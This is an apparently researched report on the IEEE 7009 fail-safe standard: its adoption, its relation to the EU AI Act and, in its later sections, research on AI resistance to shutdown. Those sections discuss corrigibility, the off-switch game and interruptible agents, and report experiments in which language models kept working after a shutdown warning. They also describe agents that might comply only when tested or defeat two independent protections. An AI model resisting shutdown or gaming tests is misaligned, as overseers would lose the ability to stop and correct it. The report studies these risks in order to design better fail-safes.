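Each of these methods needs something that a component trained on data may not provide. A proof needs a specification, and nobody can write a complete one for "recognise a person in a tunnel". Farrell and colleagues give two examples of requirements that are hard to specify: avoiding collisions with pedestrians, and politely letting people pass when culturally appropriate. Even the first assumes that the system can identify pedestrians.

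Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks, for instance that no brightness change of up to 2% makes the drone's camera software overlook the wall in a given image. The VNN-COMP competition compares tools for proofs of this general kind. But a proof about one image and its near neighbours doesn't cover a tunnel that looks quite different. Farrell and colleagues also list scale and the limited range of properties the tools can express as current obstacles.

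Another approach restricts what the system can do. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, a *shield* blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule, both in training and in use. The shield needs a correct simplified model of the surroundings. If the ventilation duct is missing from that model, the shield won't stop the drone from flying into it.

The 299 trials apply only to the version that the team tested, so the team may need to repeat them after an update. If the maker retrains the camera software every month and each round takes four weeks, the team will spend nearly all its time testing. Farrell and colleagues propose methods that let engineers re-verify only the affected parts, but it can be hard to tell which parts a retrained network affects.

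Engineers can avoid some of this by building the fail-safe without learned parts, like the non-AI safety functions in ISO/IEC's technical report. They can then test it once with the methods above and leave it unchanged while the AI system changes.

Even then, an update can invalidate the tests. Suppose the ground robot from the earlier example gets an update that teaches its route planner to travel at 2.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s. The robot now needs about 3.6 m to stop and hits the obstacle 3 m away, even though its braking system hasn't changed. A speed limit enforced outside the learned software would prevent this accident, but only if someone had realised that the braking tests depended on speed.

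Unfamiliar conditions are the hardest of the three problems, because they undermine the assumption that trials resemble real demands. Farrell and colleagues suggest specifying perception in terms of probability, so that a component has to work reliably on data similar to its training data. That makes testing possible, but someone still has to determine whether a dusty tunnel counts as similar. They note that developers usually deal with this by limiting the system to an *operational design domain*, a defined set of conditions in which it has to work. A drone certified for clean tunnels then needs a reliable way to tell when the air is no longer clean.

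According to the workshop report, the nuclear industry makes limited use of AI because it is hard to show that AI is safe for specific operations.

### What a weak-to-strong scale would have to measure

IEEE 7001, a standard in the same series, is an example of a graded standard, with transparency levels from 0 to 5 for each stakeholder group. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material, and the higher ones require functions that explain what the system just did or would do in a given situation. An assessor can check most of this by inspection, since a system either has an explanation function or it doesn't. The levels for different groups don't need to be combined into one score.

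The strength of a fail-safe is harder to inspect because it depends largely on how often the fail-safe fails. Two drones may both have a return routine, and only hundreds of trials will show that one routine fails ten times as often as the other. IEC 61508's integrity levels grade failure rates, but they apply to one protective function at a time and don't specify which failures the designers should have covered.

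General capability ratings don't show whether a fail-safe works either. LENS, an evaluation framework described in the workshop report, grades autonomous systems on eight capabilities, including dependability, the ability to perform tasks without systematic errors. A drone that rarely fails could score well on dependability even if it falls on a miner every time it fails.

A single grade would also mislead buyers, because which drone leaves fewer failures unhandled can depend on where it flies. Suppose drone A handles only lost beacons and fails in 1 in 1,000 of those cases. Drone B handles lost beacons, broken rotors and blocked cameras, but fails in 1 in 50 cases. In a rough mine with 50 lost beacons and 10 other failures per 10,000 flights, A leaves about 10 failures unhandled and B about 1. In a cleaner mine with 50 lost beacons and 0.5 other failures per 10,000 flights, A leaves about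 0.55 unhandled and B about 1.

A useful scale would therefore need separate grades, each tied to stated operating conditions, for at least the range of failures the system handles, how reliably it handles them, and how safe its final state is. The strength of the evidence should have its own grade, because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that the maker estimated from a simulation deserves less trust than one that an independent laboratory measured in a mine. Separate grades would also show makers how to improve a weak system, which the 2017 proposal also promised. A system with a low grade for its range of failures needs more fallbacks, while one with a low grade for evidence may only need more tests.

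Some of these grades could follow the IEEE 7001 model closely. An assessor can check by inspection whether a drone has a defined response to each failure on a list, or whether its kill switch has its own receiver. Makers might design for the list, but assessors could reduce that risk by choosing some of the injected faults themselves and not announcing them in advance. Measuring reliability would still require trials, so the top grades would be expensive, and a small firm that updates its software every month might never earn them.

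## Who uses the standard

More than two years after IEEE 7009 was published, there is little public evidence that anyone uses it to build, buy or regulate autonomous systems. The table lists possible kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What has turned up |
|---|---|
| Listing in a catalogue | At least four catalogues in Europe |
| Citation in research | One report cites the published standard, and at least three works cite the earlier project |
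| Reference in guidance or law | None |
| Use in procurement | None |
| Certification against the standard | None |
| Named product built to it | None |

Two web searches for adopters of the standard or products that conform to it found none. The searches did not cover tender databases, legal collections or certification registers, so the lack of examples in procurement, law and certification is weak evidence that the standard is not used there.

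The searches found no users, but they could easily have missed a handful of firms, especially in defence, where companies publish little about their designs. If one user in twenty mentioned the standard somewhere a web search would find it, the chance of missing every user would be about 8% with 50 firms (0.95⁵⁰) and about 60% with ten. Wide use is therefore unlikely.

### The traces that exist

Four catalogues list IEEE 7009, but a listing doesn't show that any engineer has read it. StandICT, the European database, still uses the project number P7009 and files the standard under "Web 4.0 and virtual worlds", so a drone engineer browsing by subject would probably miss it. The German standards body, DIN, sells it from 73.90 euros, although IEEE gives it away. The Finnish listing, SFS's *IEEE 7009-2024* (2024), has no price. Britain's AI Standards Hub also lists the standard.

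Research citations are also few. Three works cited P7009 in 2020, before there was a finished text to apply. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* calls it the applicable standard, still under development. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a set of technical notes, lists it in its references, and Fisher and colleagues include it in a table of standards.

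A search of one large preprint archive found only one paper that cites the published standard, the 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues. That citation is not independent, because two of the workshop's organisers had co-written the P7009 group's conference paper. Engineers who apply a standard rarely write papers about it, so the lack of citations is stronger evidence of low interest among researchers than of low use in industry.

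Public interest looks modest too. People from 17 countries registered for Wallace's lecture in November 2024, but the recording's page showed only 69 views in a copy from 27 July 2026. In a forum post signed mu, someone who had attended a few of the group's meetings recommended the IEEE 7000 series for "citations, cross-collaboration, or just inspiration". The closest thing to a product is the robot supplier's page, described earlier, on applying P7009 to simulated shop robots.

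### Certification

IEEE's certification programme for autonomous systems, CertifAIEd, assesses ethics. IEEE describes four phases, in which its experts agree the scope with the developer, work out which ethical criteria apply, assess the product and award a mark. IEEE says the criteria cover algorithmic bias, transparency, privacy and accountability. They can vary with the application, so an assessor might ask who is responsible for a crash. But the mine drone could probably earn the mark without anyone testing how it responds when its radio link is cut.

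Safety certification lets factories compare industrial robots from different suppliers. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certifies Universal Robots' arms to ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, and their safety functions to ISO 13849-1 at Performance Level d, Category 3. Level d means that a safety function has less than one chance in a million of failing dangerously in any hour, and Category 3 means that no single fault disables it. IEEE's page for the published IEEE 7009 describes no comparable rating, although some catalogues still show the 2017 scope, which included a scale from weak to strong.

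### What the EU AI Act asks for

Regulation could create demand for IEEE 7009 that the market has not. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, and two of its articles use terms from fail-safe design.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to use a stop button or similar procedure that allows the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. If an AI system controls the pumps of a town's water supply, a stop button that turned off the pumps could leave a hospital without water. The safe state is more likely to be the last setting an engineer approved, with a person at the controls. The provider therefore has to choose a safe state and show that the system reaches it, which is the kind of problem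 IEEE 7009 addresses.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It says providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a provider who makes the system robust in another way does not need a fail-safe plan.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties, which VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists in its guidance on human oversight. They include suspending use when risks or malfunctions arise (Article 26). The water company would therefore need its own procedure for taking the pumps out of automatic control, which is closer to the subject of P7009.1 than to that of IEEE 7009.

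These articles don't cover most of the machines the P7009 group seems to have had in mind. The Act leaves cars, trains, aircraft and many drones to their own sector laws, and mainly asks the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when adding to those laws. Its separate duties for general-purpose AI models do not include providing a stop function, so the developers of the most capable models largely choose their own shutdown measures.

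The demand will also arrive later than planned. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses named in the Act, such as water supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review that month.

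### The European standards behind the Act

A company can meet the Act's requirements in any way it can justify, but the easiest way is to follow a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Following one gives the company a legal presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has cited the standard. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the three bodies that write these standards. IEEE is not one of them, so IEEE 7009 cannot confer the presumption unless one of the three adopts it.

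The drafts so far show no sign of that. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) has no normative references (documents that a user must also follow), and its 21-entry bibliography lists no standard from the IEEE 7000 series. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) has one normative reference, to another European draft.

The quality-management standard has since become final, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as its effective date. The 2025 draft covered matters such as documentation and monitoring after sale, but not stopping a system.

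A draft on human oversight, the German edition of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), comes closest to the subject of IEEE 7009. Its contents list includes a clause called "Safe state transition" and others on reaction time, overload, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The same difficulties stopped cars at San Francisco's dark junctions and make a remote operator useless to a robot 3 m from an obstacle. The contents list does not show whether the draft cites IEEE 7009. DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments, so the text may still change.

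Fail-safe plans under Article 15 belong in a standard on robustness, which seems further behind. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. In August 2026, DIN recorded the start of a project on accuracy alone, and the robustness standard has no known public draft.

In the meantime, a provider could use IEEE 7009 but would get no presumption of conformity. The 2025 quality-management draft tells providers to select technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements, and a note says these need not come from a standards body. The maker of the pump controller could therefore name IEEE 7009 in its compliance file, but it would have to show itself that following the standard satisfies Article 14.

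### The Commission's review of IEEE standards

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reviewed eight IEEE documents against the proposed text before the Act became law (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023, *AI Watch*). Two experts assessed each document independently, then agreed on scores from 0 to 1 for how well it covered each relevant article. The researchers found useful material on managing risk in IEEE 7000, on human oversight and record-keeping in P7001, and on bias in P7003, and encouraged European standards writers to draw on it.

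P7009 was not among the eight documents reviewed, and the review does not explain why. Drafts were eligible, since IEEE shared drafts of P7001 and P7003 for the review. The P7009 text may not have been ready, since its ballot was still ten months away. The timing was unlucky, because the review listed human oversight and robustness among the subjects where mature standards would be of special interest. Soler Garrido and colleagues said they might cover more of the series in future reports, but no review of IEEE 7009 is known.

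The reviewers also expected most of the international material for the EU AI Act to come from ISO and IEC, whose agreements with CEN and CENELEC make adoption easier. A later brief from the Joint Research Centre also describes ISO and IEC work as something Europe can adopt. IEEE standards can reach Europe indirectly, through ISO and IEC. Those two bodies were already adopting IEEE 7000, which the reviewers thought would make European adoption easier.

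There is no sign that IEEE 7009 has started down that route, and ISO and IEC are writing their own series, TS 22440, on functional safety and AI systems. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the series among the major standards in development. The sheet does not list IEEE 7009, but it covers only ISO/IEC and European committees.

### Why sector standards win

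| Standard | Subject | Why companies use it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety in any industry | Sector standards build on it, and independent bodies certify components to it |
| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of road vehicles | Carmakers expect it of their suppliers |
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Many countries require it or a national equivalent |
| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | Developers use it to structure a safety case |
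| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design of any autonomous system | No known requirement |

None of these standards is law by itself, but customers, regulators or assessors ask for the older ones. Hyundai Robotics' *Applicable Standards*, a page in a robot controller's manual, lists ISO 10218 and several parts of IEC 61508 as standards the company applied. A maker of steering motors has to give carmakers evidence under ISO 26262. Following IEEE 7009 as well would only add work, because no carmaker is known to accept it in place of ISO 26262.

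A sector standard can also give more specific instructions. ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the development has to be. Rating how easily people could avoid the harm makes little sense for a mine drone that has lost its pilot, or for a household robot whose owner is asleep. A standard that covers cars, drones and household robots has to leave more to the developer's judgement, which makes compliance harder for an assessor to check.

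UL 4600 is the closest rival to IEEE 7009 for driverless vehicles. The American safety organisation UL published it in 2020, four years before IEEE 7009, which gave it a head start in the industry with perhaps the most urgent need to convince the public that its machines fail safely. Developers who follow it write a safety case, which must address a list of hazards and common mistakes or explain why they don't apply. Like IEEE 7009, it is voluntary.

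IEC 61508 shows that a general standard can succeed. It gave committees in many industries a common method to adapt, and it now influences companies that never read it. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* notes that ISO 26262 is one of its best-known derivatives. The IEEE entry in the AI Standards Hub classifies IEEE 7009 as "horizontal", meaning not tied to one sector, but the standard arrived after many sectors had written their own rules. It could still influence the next editions of those rules, but this would take years, and they might only cite it in a bibliography.

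Existing standards neglect uncertainty and autonomy, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* also found, which leaves a gap for IEEE 7009 to fill. The gap is widest for machines without a well-established standard, such as drones that fly themselves out of mines. The case for household robots is less clear, because ISO 13482 already covers the safety of personal care robots. For a small firm with an unusual machine, IEEE 7009, which is free and about 45 pages long, may be more practical than the seven parts of IEC 61508.

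The P7009 group evidently knew about the problem, given its two contrasting use cases. In the abstract of their conference paper, Farrell and colleagues say they will present a collective view of the standard's development, but they do not explain there why a firm whose sector has its own standard should also use this one.

An accident could create demand for the standard faster than any committee could. When the drone at Goodwood flew out of its pilot's control in 2019, P7009 was still a draft. After a similar crash today, an investigator, insurer or court could ask the maker why it had not followed a published standard that is free to read.

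## Why a capable AI system might avoid shutdown

Fail-safe engineering assumes that a system may break but will not deliberately defeat the mechanism that stops it. A corroded connector in the mine drone's receiver may fail at a bad moment, but only by chance, and it fails the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. A team can therefore multiply failure probabilities and treat 299 successful trials as evidence about the next flight.

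The assumption is safe for the drone. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is easy to program a simple agent (a system that selects actions to reach a goal) to switch off when someone presses a button. This becomes harder when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent without a button.

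Writers on this subject often say that an AI agent "prefers" an action or has an "incentive" to take it. They mean that the action scores higher than the alternatives on whatever the agent maximises, and the terms don't imply that the agent has feelings.

### Why many goals favour staying on

Suppose a software agent scores one point per invoice and has 100 invoices left. If there is a 30% chance that its operator switches it off before it starts, it expects 70 points. If it first spends the time for five invoices disabling the switch, it expects 95. An agent that simply maximises the score will disable the switch, even though its programmers never gave it the goal of staying on. Soares and colleagues apply the same reasoning to corrections. If programmers replace the score an agent maximises with a different one, the agent will do badly on the original score, so it has a reason to resist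 the change even if it can tell that they always meant the new one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this reasoning needs more assumptions than people usually state. An agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people ask of it. If the invoice agent also lost 50 points for ignoring its operator, it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad disputes the use of the shutdown argument to claim that people could not switch off an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals has a reason to stop. He grants that experiments give some support to the weaker claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.

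Some theorems also show that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, in the sense that swapping rewards between outcomes can turn any goal that favours shutdown into several that don't. A 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applies this to an agent in a situation it never met in training, assuming that all goals consistent with its training are equally likely. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because trained systems generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem of this kind, arguing that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its goals tells us little about how it will behave under the goals it has.

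The dispute is therefore largely about how closely training ties a system's goals to what its developers meant, which nobody can yet measure well. Fail-safe designers should account for resistance to shutdown if it is possible in some systems, because fail-safes exist for cases that designers hope to avoid.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Such an agent at least tolerates being altered or turned off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds new systems. To study a small part of this, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

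1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal score if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. The agent then has a reason to interfere with the button unless the fixed score equals the score it expects from normal work. Suppose it expects 10 points from normal work and the chance of a press is 50%. If shutting down earns 4 points, the agent expects 7 in total, and it can raise this to 9 by blocking the button, even if it loses 1 point doing so. If shutting down earns 15, it expects 12.5 and can raise this to 15 by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

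The right figure also changes as the agent works. An agent that has a stroke of luck expects more from carrying on, so a balanced score stops being balanced. *Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, deals with this by adding a correction *f* to the shutdown score:

*f* = E[*N* | no press] − E[*S* | press]

Here *N* is the normal score, *S* is the shutdown score, and E is the average the agent expects. If the agent expects 10 from normal work and 4 from shutting down, *f* is 6. If luck raises the 10 to 25, *f* rises to 21. The agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press, because *f* is then fixed and only *S* depends on what it does next.

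Soares and colleagues show that this meets the first requirement but fails others. Before the press, the agent's expected total equals its expected normal score, so *S* plays no part in its calculations. The agent breaks the fourth requirement in their example, where it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button takes any effort at all, the agent skips it, however much damage the machines would do by carrying on.

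The correction also rewards what the paper calls managing the news. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the only case without a press is heads, so it expects 10. A more capable agent might arrange to do something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people shut it down.

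Soares and colleagues also dislike the idea of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover, and they would rather build one that has no reason to look. They conclude that the problem is open. Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward score can satisfy all five of their criteria across a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. The proof does not rule out designs with several separate scores.

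Another approach is to make shutdown the AI's goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that such an AI would act as a tripwire, because if it escaped human control it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. This agent violates the third requirement, since it could threaten people until they shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider this risk less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

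### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what benefits her. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the user always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so letting her decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot therefore gains 2 on average by leaving its off switch alone, because her decision gives it information that it lacks.

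If she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth:

9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*

| Overseer's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 7 | Wait |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7 | Wait |
| 18% | 7.02 | 7 | Wait, barely |
| 25% | 6.25 | 7 | Act at once |

Waiting is worse than acting at once when *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. This limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the error rate is below about 2%. If the robot is certain, any error by the overseer is a reason to bypass her. An overconfident robot is therefore dangerous even if its goal is to help.

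Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which bypassing human oversight is right. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows fairly well how to drive there and the child is a poor judge. They also model an overseer who errs mostly when little is at stake. If she blocked 12% of the good actions but allowed only 2% of the bad ones, waiting for her decision would be worth about 7.9, compared with 7.7 if her error rate were a constant 12%.

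The robot has an incentive to wait only when a shutdown would carry information about the value of its action. If lightning stops it with probability *q*, whatever the action is worth, waiting is worth 7(1 − *q*), which is less than the 7 it expects from acting immediately. An automatic fail-safe whose alarms are usually false is similar, because a stop is only weak evidence that the action is harmful. If 1% of alarms are real, as with the monitor described earlier, the robot would do better to override an alarm unless ignoring a real anomaly did more than 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

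Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait, but the robot generates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Beyond that point, it gets worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later papers relax the assumptions of the original game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game for overseers who may not be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates a person's preferences from her messages, and the paper shows that if her rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives each side information that the other lacks, which changes the robot's incentives in ways that are hard to predict.

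Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their model the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources could disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide for itself. The model's larger assumption is that the robot aims to benefit the person. The 2015 corrigibility paper describes an agent that instead aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and want to find out, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

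### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and reward can also learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. Going out therefore earns only about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, though its owner would still rather have the boxes brought in.

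They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after any such interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They first change how the interruption works. The operator's button temporarily replaces the robot's choice of action, so the stop enters its records as something it did rather than something that happened to it. Whether this is enough depends on the learning rule. Two common rules estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* plus the discounted value of what follows:

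- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the best action available in the next state *s*′.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, with no discounting (γ = 1). Q-learning values going outside at 1 however often someone presses the button, because carrying is still the best action available. Sarsa includes the forced stops in its average and values going outside at 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. After a forced stop, the modified Sarsa updates with an action that it would have chosen itself.

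The proofs rely on conditions that don't suit an emergency stop well. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so the button can't be fully reliable at first, and its reliability must rise towards 100% as the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers chose the right reward. An agent that acts as though nobody will press the button again has no reason to keep the button working.

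"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that interruptions need not teach an idealised agent to resist them, even if the agent learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The paper offers this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It leaves open whether the same is true of policy search, in which learning adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Most methods developers use to train language models on rewards are policy search methods.

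### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argues in *The shutdown problem* that it is difficult to deny capable agents the means to resist shutdown, and that doing so would make them less useful, since they rely on tools such as web browsers and robot limbs. He therefore looks for preferences that would remove the motive to resist. His theorem shows that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent a press of the shutdown button, and one that prefers shutdown will try to cause a press. An agent avoids both only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and any small change breaks the tie.

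Thornley's proposed solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Someone choosing between two careers may have no preference, and may still have none if one salary rises by £10. An agent could likewise lack a preference between a short run and a long one, even if one were made slightly better, while still preferring the better of two runs of equal length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, which Thornley wrote with four colleagues, proposes training agents to be neutral in this way about when they get shut down.

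Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Thornley's group in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The trained agents chose between short and long games almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad argues that this gives up too much. If the short game has 1 coin and the long one has 100, an agent that chooses at random averages about 50, while an ordinary agent learns to choose the long game. Outside a game, a system trained this way might pass up a long, useful task for a short one.

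He also questions the theorem, which assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. When a person asks an agent to stop, the request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also object to ignoring the request. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game, and it too works only if the agent cares about what people want. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent doesn't, and I think that is worth a substantial loss in performance for systems whose goals nobody can check.

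It is less clear that the preference gap would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make advance commitments that complete their preferences, which would bring back the motive to resist shutdown. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes their related claim that agents with incomplete preferences end up choosing strategies that are worse in every respect.

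### Malfunction, anomaly or neither

IEEE's 2017 request for P7009 concerns systems that keep running after a malfunction. Like the drone whose map omits a ventilation duct, the invoice agent that disables its switch has no broken part, and its software does what the score rewards. But if its specification requires it to halt within two seconds of a command, failing to halt is a failure, and the fault lies in the score its developers chose. A developer can therefore largely settle whether disabling the switch counts as a malfunction by writing the stop command into the specification.

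The follow-on project, P7009.1, would apply more readily than IEEE 7009, because behaviour can be anomalous without any identified fault. Open resistance to a stop command surely qualifies as anomalous, but quiet avoidance may not. An agent that learns of a planned shutdown might write unusually persuasive progress reports until its manager postpones the shutdown, and each report would look normal. A detector trained on the agent's past behaviour would also fail to flag resistance that had been there all along.

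A self-driving car that ignores a toddler's attempt to switch it off is doing what its makers intended. If an agent would resist shutdown but its operator has never tried to stop it, it has not yet done anything for a monitor to detect.

### Fail-safes for a system that does not cooperate

A fail-safe that needs no cooperation from the system still helps in all of these cases. If a relay on a separate network cuts the power to the invoice agent's server, and the agent has no access to that network, the shutdown works whatever the agent's goals are. The operator can install the relay without first solving an open problem in decision theory. Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to build a system that would resist shutdown if it could. That is a good argument against relying on the relay alone, but not against having one.

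The relay stops only what runs on that server. If the agent has started a second agent elsewhere, or has passwords for other machines, cutting the server's power may achieve little. Designers need to list the ways the agent could affect the fail-safe, including by sending messages to the people who operate it, much as they would list the hazards of a drone.

The order of the fallbacks also matters more when a system may not cooperate. For the mine drone, a controlled flight home is usually better than cutting the rotors. On the building site, stopping heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but safely dismantling a half-finished structure would leave parts of the agent running for hours or days. During a controlled stop, the system still has control and can act on the information that shutdown is coming. If it may not cooperate, it is safer to have simple, separate equipment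 carry out the controlled stop, or to accept a rougher stop.

A capable AI system makes it harder to claim that two protections are independent. If each protection misses about 3% of hazardous events at random, both will miss about one event in 1,100. That figure assumes that nobody is choosing the events. A system that can model both protections might find a situation that both miss and steer into it. The system would then be a common cause of failure, and checking for shared components such as batteries or sensors would not reveal it.

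Test evidence weakens for a similar reason. Suppose an agent would resist 5% of real shutdowns but complies whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99 times in 100. It then resists in only 0.05% of trials and has an 86% chance of passing 299 in a row. If it couldn't recognise tests, its chance of passing them all would be less than one in a million. Engineers can rely on the result of 299 tests of the relay because it behaves the same way in a test as in service.

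## Shutdown tests and incidents with AI agents

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models resist shutdown. They gave the models a list of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. The team counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

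The 2026 version of the study, which Thorstad reviews, covers 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the team added that it should stop even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% only when the team told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, the team tightened the wording after critics blamed the resistance on ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives.

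A protective function that fails once in 50 demands would fall in the lowest of IEC 61508's four integrity levels. A safety engineer would also object that the models could access the mechanism meant to stop them.

### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

A Google DeepMind team repeated the experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times. The table shows the results from the team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*.

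| Instruction to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early. In the runs that failed despite the instruction to comply, the model's written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. The two clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. When the team asked for a shutdown only after the task was done, all three models complied every time.

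The team concluded that the models had misjudged which instruction took priority, and that the experiment was too sensitive to wording to reveal a drive for self-preservation. The team did not claim that its instructions would work elsewhere. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well when the team tried them.

One commenter on the post objected that the models had still worked out that staying on helped them finish the task. A clear instruction outweighed that reasoning, but developers cannot write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with some goal. Another commenter replied that following instructions explains everything the experiment found, so there is no need to assume a general tendency towards self-preservation.

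Thorstad sides mostly with the sceptics. He points out that the test used a single task, which involved no significant harm, and that the problem lay largely with one of the 13 models. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They matter less to someone designing a fail-safe, which has to stop a machine even when the machine has misunderstood its instructions. People who stop a machine in a hurry also rarely explain what should happen to its unfinished work.

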